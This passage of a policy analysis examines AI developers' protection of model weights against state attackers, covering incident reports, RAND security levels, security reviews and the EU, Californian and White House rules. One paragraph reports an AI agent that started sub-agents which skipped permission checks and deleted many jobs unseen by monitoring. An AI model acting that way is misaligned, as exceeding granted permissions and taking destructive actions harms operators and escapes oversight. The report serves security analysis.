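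Two incidents in the Risk Report suggest that attackers weaker than a state can still find gaps. In one, in April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to several models. The key gave them access to the restricted Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not get any weights. But Anthropic was slow to notice the access, and slow detection also matters for weight theft, because a limit on outgoing data helps only if someone sees the leak in time.

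In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor these agents, so the company discovered the incident from the damage. A spy who only copied files would not have been discovered this way. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all AI use on sensitive clusters.

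In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who had doubted the value of such reports, calls some of the revelations "rather alarming" but thanks the company for disclosing what it did not have to. The disclosure is useful because it says which attackers are out of scope, so readers can compare Anthropic's security with Anthropic's own recommendation. They cannot do this for OpenAI.

### The automated research threshold and the training delay

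One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is to double the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings two years' worth. Anthropic's example assumes that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and get three times as much out of it through better methods, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

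In August, Claude wrote a large majority of the code Anthropic merged into its production systems, and the company thought AI had sped up its research significantly but not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but rud.is noted that it was less confident in that rating than before, partly because its models had reached the top of its best tests, so the tests could no longer measure how much they were improving.

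Less than three months later, on 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public in the United States. The company based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

The policy counts expected doublings, which is a strength. By the time a company observes a doubling, it already has the models that caused it, and a spy can steal them.

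Anthropic recommends security of roughly SL4 at this threshold, which means stopping most of a leading state's routine operations. Its August statement suggests that it was not close, because it placed states with novel zero-day chains out of scope. Anthropic was investing heavily to reach SL4, but the lead times discussed earlier make it very unlikely that it closed the gap between August and November.

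The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to close the gap either. Besides its "moonshot" research, the company only has to discuss the gap in its next Risk Report, which is due by about mid-February 2027.

Anthropic nevertheless delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The aim was to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

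The company's voluntary six-week delay counts against the critics' prediction that a company would not stop unless it was obliged to. The company can still end the delay whenever it chooses, and six weeks is enough time to tighten access rules but not to build a shielded data centre. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If they are right, the delay gives the company almost no extra time to prepare.

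The 14-day wait is even less relevant to theft. It gives staff time to examine a new model before they use it, but the model's weights already exist and could be stolen during those two weeks.

Google DeepMind has not had to apply its highest level. In October, it found for Gemini 4 Argon that AI research had not significantly accelerated from end to end, so by its own assessment neither SL3 nor SL4 was due. Its conclusion differs from Anthropic's partly because the companies define their thresholds differently, and an expectation about future models would not meet Google's. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and Google would have less time to prepare.

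### The December security reviews

The best available evidence on how well OpenAI and Anthropic are protected is a *Financial Times* report from 4 December. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that security reviews had placed both companies at or just below SL3. The newspaper attributed the ratings to two people familiar with the matter.

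Brianna Rosen, who once served on the National Security Council and has researched how well the two companies are protected, agreed on the record. She told the newspaper they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what protection against a country like China requires.

Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had characterised the reviews and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact rating. Many of the measures that separate SL2 from SL3, such as limits on how many employees can read the weights, are invisible from outside, and a reviewer who cannot see a protection may assume it is missing. A reviewer without access can also miss a company's mistakes and rate its security too highly. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

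The objection matters much less when the attacker is a state. Anthropic had written in August that it could not stop a state using novel zero-day chains, so it is below SL4 by both its own account and the reviews. The only possible disagreement between them is whether it fully meets SL3. OpenAI has published no such statement about itself, so the conclusion about OpenAI depends more on Rosen, the unnamed sources and the reviews.

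A single rating can also hide differences within a company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the rating describes the companies, not particular models. Either company might guard its newest unreleased model much more closely than the ones it sells.

The ratings give a rough idea of the pace of improvement. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2. If both estimates are about right, OpenAI and Anthropic moved up at most one level in around 19 months. At that pace they would reach SL4 around the middle of 2028, though that step is harder. Two rough estimates by different people can't support a forecast, but they don't suggest that either company was close to SL4 when its highest threshold became relevant.

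Another incident suggests that attackers may not need as many people as RAND's classes imply. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported in September that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI with the help of one of Anthropic's models. Reaching a company's model weights may require getting through several more layers of security, but three people is far fewer than the ten professionals in RAND's example of an OC3 operation. If a model can do much of a specialist's work, a criminal group may be able to attempt what used to take a state, and a state can attempt more operations at once. A company that kept the same security measures could then become less secure.

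The value of a theft is also rising. In the same week as the reviews, the US National Security Agency warned that leading AI companies had made undisclosed discoveries that threatened some widely used encryption. A state that stole a model capable of such discoveries might be able to repeat them. It might also steal the discoveries themselves, which would take up far less space than the weights, so a limit on outgoing data would do little to protect them.

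None of this shows whether a state has already stolen a frontier model. An intelligence service that succeeded would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the company might never notice, so the lack of a known theft is weak evidence that the defences have worked. A theft would also not prove that a late standard was to blame, since a determined state might get past SL4 too.

Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen acknowledged better security could slow the companies' research. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, thinks the companies' spending on security doesn't match how they describe the risks of AI. "The labs could do a lot more," she said, and they should "be required to".

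## Whether industry-wide rules could meet the companies' condition

Anthropic and Google both make SL4 conditional on adoption by the whole field, and a law covering every leading developer would address that condition. RAND thinks SL5 will also require government assistance. As of early December 2026, governments have provided little of this kind of regulation or assistance.

The main rules that touch on weight security are the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's law SB 53, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. None of them clearly requires a developer to protect its model weights from state-level attackers.

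| Rule | Attackers a developer must stop | Level or disclosure | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors" | The developer sets its own goal, must meet it, and reports it to regulators | Voluntary to sign, but backed by the EU's AI Act |
| SB 53 | None named | Disclosure of the developer's own practices, which it must then follow | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
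| White House Accord | None named for theft | Controls on models, with minimum standards internal to each company | None |

### The EU lets developers choose the attacker

The AI Act requires developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to protect those models adequately against cyberattacks. The Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. Signing is voluntary, but regulators assume that a company following the Code also complies with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this "presumption of conformity" a strong incentive. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Since 2 August 2026, EU regulators have been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.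 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, a company must set a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its defences are meant to stop. In setting it, the company must consider its models' current and expected capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not identify attackers this clearly, so the Code already fills one gap that critics complained about.

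Whether a company's security goal under the Code must include states depends on who counts as an "expected" attacker. A company could hardly argue that no state would want a model that automates AI research, so regulators could interpret the current wording to cover states without new legislation. But the Code doesn't distinguish routine state operations from top-priority ones. A company might also include states in its goal but count only their broad, untargeted attacks, which is roughly how Anthropic limited ASL-3.

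The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) set RAND's SL3 as the minimum for signatories, one level below what Anthropic and Google recommend for their most dangerous models. METR included the same minimum in a template framework based on that draft. The final Code mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a company can compare its security with. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written after the final Code, still uses SL3 for several dangerous capabilities but notes that the Code does not prescribe these tiers.

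The final Code is more specific about measures. For unreleased weights, a company should keep a register of every device that stores them, encrypt them in storage and in transit, decrypt them only into temporary memory, and limit how much data can leave through interfaces with access to them. It should also use confidential computing "as appropriate". RAND recommends confidential computing at SL4, so one of the main defences against states already appears in a text with some legal force. A company can substitute other measures if they achieve the same objective. This addresses part of Anthropic's complaint about rigid lists, because a regulator could set the objective and let the company choose how to meet it.

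The Code can do less for the models that matter most, because a company has to report to regulators on its security only when it puts a model on the market. If it trains a model that can automate research and keeps it for internal use, the duty to secure the model may still apply, but the company doesn't have to file that report. This could be common if such models are worth more inside the company than as products.

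The second is an exemption for any model less capable than at least one open-weight model. This is sensible, but it can make the duty short-lived. Going by Raschka's December comparison, the security requirements might stop applying to a closed model about three months after its release. The Code doesn't explain how to treat a model that is worse than an open-weight model overall but better at hacking.

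Europe is most likely to reach a common security level through a shared interpretation of the Code. The European Commission describes a taskforce of signatories, chaired by its AI Office, that is meant to make companies apply the Code consistently. If that group agreed that a model capable of automating research requires a Security Goal equivalent to SL4, several leading developers would have to meet the same standard. Regulators also see the companies' reports without the redactions that make public comparison difficult.

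The United Kingdom has not gone as far. Its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and sets baseline requirements, which the government hopes to turn into a global standard.

### California requires disclosure

OpenAI cites SB 53 and the EU Code as reasons for its Frontier Governance Framework. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The law does not specify how strong that security must be, and it does not distinguish an intelligence service from an employee acting alone.

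The law therefore makes existing promises more binding, but it gives companies no reason to promise more.

Its reporting rule also does little to reveal espionage. A developer must tell the state about a theft of weights if the theft results in death or injury. An intelligence service that copied a model and quietly used it for research would cause neither, at least at first, so the company might not have to report the theft even if it noticed.

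### The Accord is about what models do

The White House Accord calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. They should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems unintentionally. These measures mostly respond to the summer's accidents. Mascellino does not list the theft of weights among the risks.

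Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding". It creates no new legal requirements, though *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) points out that the Accord leaves room for later laws.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies set deadlines in December. By 31 December, each should have an internal safety team, an external auditor, and a published timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies could include weight security in these standards, and even name SL4, but nothing obliges them to. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

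An auditor also needs a standard to audit against, and the companies' internal standards may not specify which kind of attacker they are meant to withstand. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still listed protocols for auditing AI companies' security among the ten most important things to develop.

Auditors have complained about the lack of rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the arrangement and asks who will audit the auditors. An auditor similarly argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that firms which do the work properly need protection from being undercut by those that don't. Both would gain business from stricter requirements, but the problem they describe is real, because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

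Past voluntary promises to the White House are a reason for doubt. In 2023, companies pledged to invest in protecting unreleased weights, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) looked for public evidence that they had done so. It gave Anthropic credit for two-person controls and other practices aimed at protecting weights, but not for limiting access to the staff who need it, because the company's policy discussed access tools without stating that they restricted access to the weights. The paper measures what companies disclose, so it could miss restrictions that a company never described.

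The Accord could still be useful as a forum. Its signatories, which include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, whose chips would need built-in protections for SL5, agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. They could use these meetings to promise one another that they will all implement SL4 starting on the same day, and they already have the White House's approval.

### What help governments give

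A government can provide things a company cannot easily buy, such as classified intelligence about who is attacking it. *AI Security Priorities* asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research what would matter most for AI security. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first, and systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers. That interest has little bearing on the top choice, since only a government can threaten another state.

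Deterrence also avoids the difficulty that worries Anthropic and Google, because a credible threat to punish theft would protect the weakest developer as well as the strongest. Developers would not have to rebuild their data centres. But a state may not be deterred if it expects never to be caught.

The US government has acted on intelligence sharing, but mostly not to protect frontier AI developers. CGTN (2026) reported that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary clearinghouse in which the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA work with companies to find and fix software flaws. This helps AI developers indirectly, because fixing flaws leaves spies fewer ways in. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), a proposed national centre for sharing information about threats to AI would leave out frontier developers, the companies whose weights states most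 want.

The same order is meant to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries" (quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). So the administration accepts the goal of stopping foreign theft, but it has not told developers what they must do to prevent it.

Officials are also testing models. In May, the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to find out what powerful models can do before they reach the market, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Testing whether a skilled team could steal the weights is a different task, and the security agencies are unusually well qualified to do it.

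Secure sites are closer to existing, at least for the government's own use. The national strategy reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies, with new technical standards. These sites are meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The government has not set the same goal for the companies that train the models it runs, even though a spy can steal a model from the company instead.

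The 30-day government review of new models may be a partial exception. Nolan (2026) reported in August that submitted models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed access logs and limits on which employees could use them. If this is accurate, companies would have to accept some of the inconvenience of SL4 for a month. But the weights exist before the review and remain valuable after it. The White House has not published the rules, so outsiders cannot tell which attackers these environments are meant to stop.

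Help with vetting staff remains mostly a proposal. *AI Security Priorities* calls for checks designed for people with access to sensitive AI, and for public funding of protections that no company can justify commercially. The Task Force's draft SL5 standard describes what companies must do in the meantime. Thiergart and colleagues, who developed it with AI companies and government partners, write that some of its requirements "approximate government security capabilities" because private methods may not be enough.

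President Biden's 2023 order, archived in AGORA as *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, required developers of the most powerful models to report how they protected the weights, both physically and against hackers. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The reporting requirement did not set a level of security, but the reports would have given officials a basis for choosing one.

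### What the companies have asked for

Anthropic has made the most specific requests. In its March 2025 submission on the Action Plan, it asked for classified channels between AI developers and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances for industry staff, and new security standards for AI infrastructure. These requests match several gaps that RAND identified. The company's later proposal, the Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, would make developers answer to an agency for catastrophic risks. It would help meet Anthropic's condition only if that agency counted theft by a state among those risks and set a level of protection against it.

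Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start" when he signed it. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

In its framework, Google does not ask governments to enforce its recommendations. On paper, OpenAI needs a common rule less, because its duty to halt at Critical applies whatever its rivals do. It would still benefit from one, since a careless rival is the main reason its framework gives for lowering its safeguards.

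### A binding SL4 rule

Critics of regulation can object that a binding rule would favour the largest firms, because much of the cost of SL4 is the same for a small developer as for a large one. If that fixed cost were $400 million a year (an invented figure), it would take up 1 per cent of a $40 billion annual budget but 40 per cent of a $1 billion one. The government's unpublished review process has already drawn similar complaints from smaller developers, and Nolan cites critics who fear that Washington is deciding who gets a head start.

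Lawmakers could limit the burden of an industry-wide security rule on small companies by applying it only to models above a capability threshold. Exempting a small company that had such a model would not make sense, because attackers could then steal the model most easily from that company. Public funding for shared secure sites would be a better way to reduce the burden than an exemption.

Open-weight developers would face a harder choice, because they can't publish a model's weights and also protect them from theft. The EU Code ends the duty to protect weights once a company publishes them. If an SL4 rule did the same, a developer could avoid the rule by publishing the weights, which would be far worse than a theft. Without that exception, the rule would ban the publication of the most capable models. Such a ban may be right for a model that can automate AI research, but imposing it is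 a much bigger decision than setting a security standard.

The administration's main worry is foreign competition. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies over regulating them when the White House presented the Accord. Sacks called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America", CGTN reported. This concern is reasonable for rules that slow research without any benefit. A rule requiring protection against theft differs because the foreign rival that would gain from slower American research would also gain from stealing the results. Whether such a rule is worthwhile depends on how much SL4 slows research.

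A rule could also demand something that companies cannot yet do. If SL4 became compulsory in January 2027, regulators would have to stop most frontier development or ignore the violations, and either would discredit the rule. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first tell the government how they protect their weights, and that the requirements then become stricter as models grow more dangerous. Companies might need support from intelligence and security agencies to reach SL5 or the upper end of SL4. *AI Integrity* suggests starting with voluntary standards from NIST and CAISI that include separate tiers for SL4 and SL5.

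The gradual approach seems better, provided it sets deadlines. A law could require a report on current defences within three months, outside tests within a year, and SL4 for the most dangerous models by a fixed later date. Such a law could also resolve the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, since no company would have to trust its rivals' promises. Voluntary standards would help willing companies coordinate but would not change the incentives of the others.

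### Developers beyond the rule's reach

No national rule binds a developer that stays outside the country's jurisdiction. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, but not to a Chinese company that serves only Chinese customers. An American SL4 law would not apply to that company either. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* therefore pairs domestic rules with international institutions modelled on those for nuclear weapons. These institutions would take much longer to negotiate than a national law.

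This gap matters less for theft than it seems to, because China does not need to steal a model from a developer it can order to cooperate. It gains from stealing foreign models that are better than its own, and in May all four companies with closed models ahead of the best open-weight one were American. A single American law could therefore have covered the models China had most reason to steal, though it would not satisfy Google's condition as worded.
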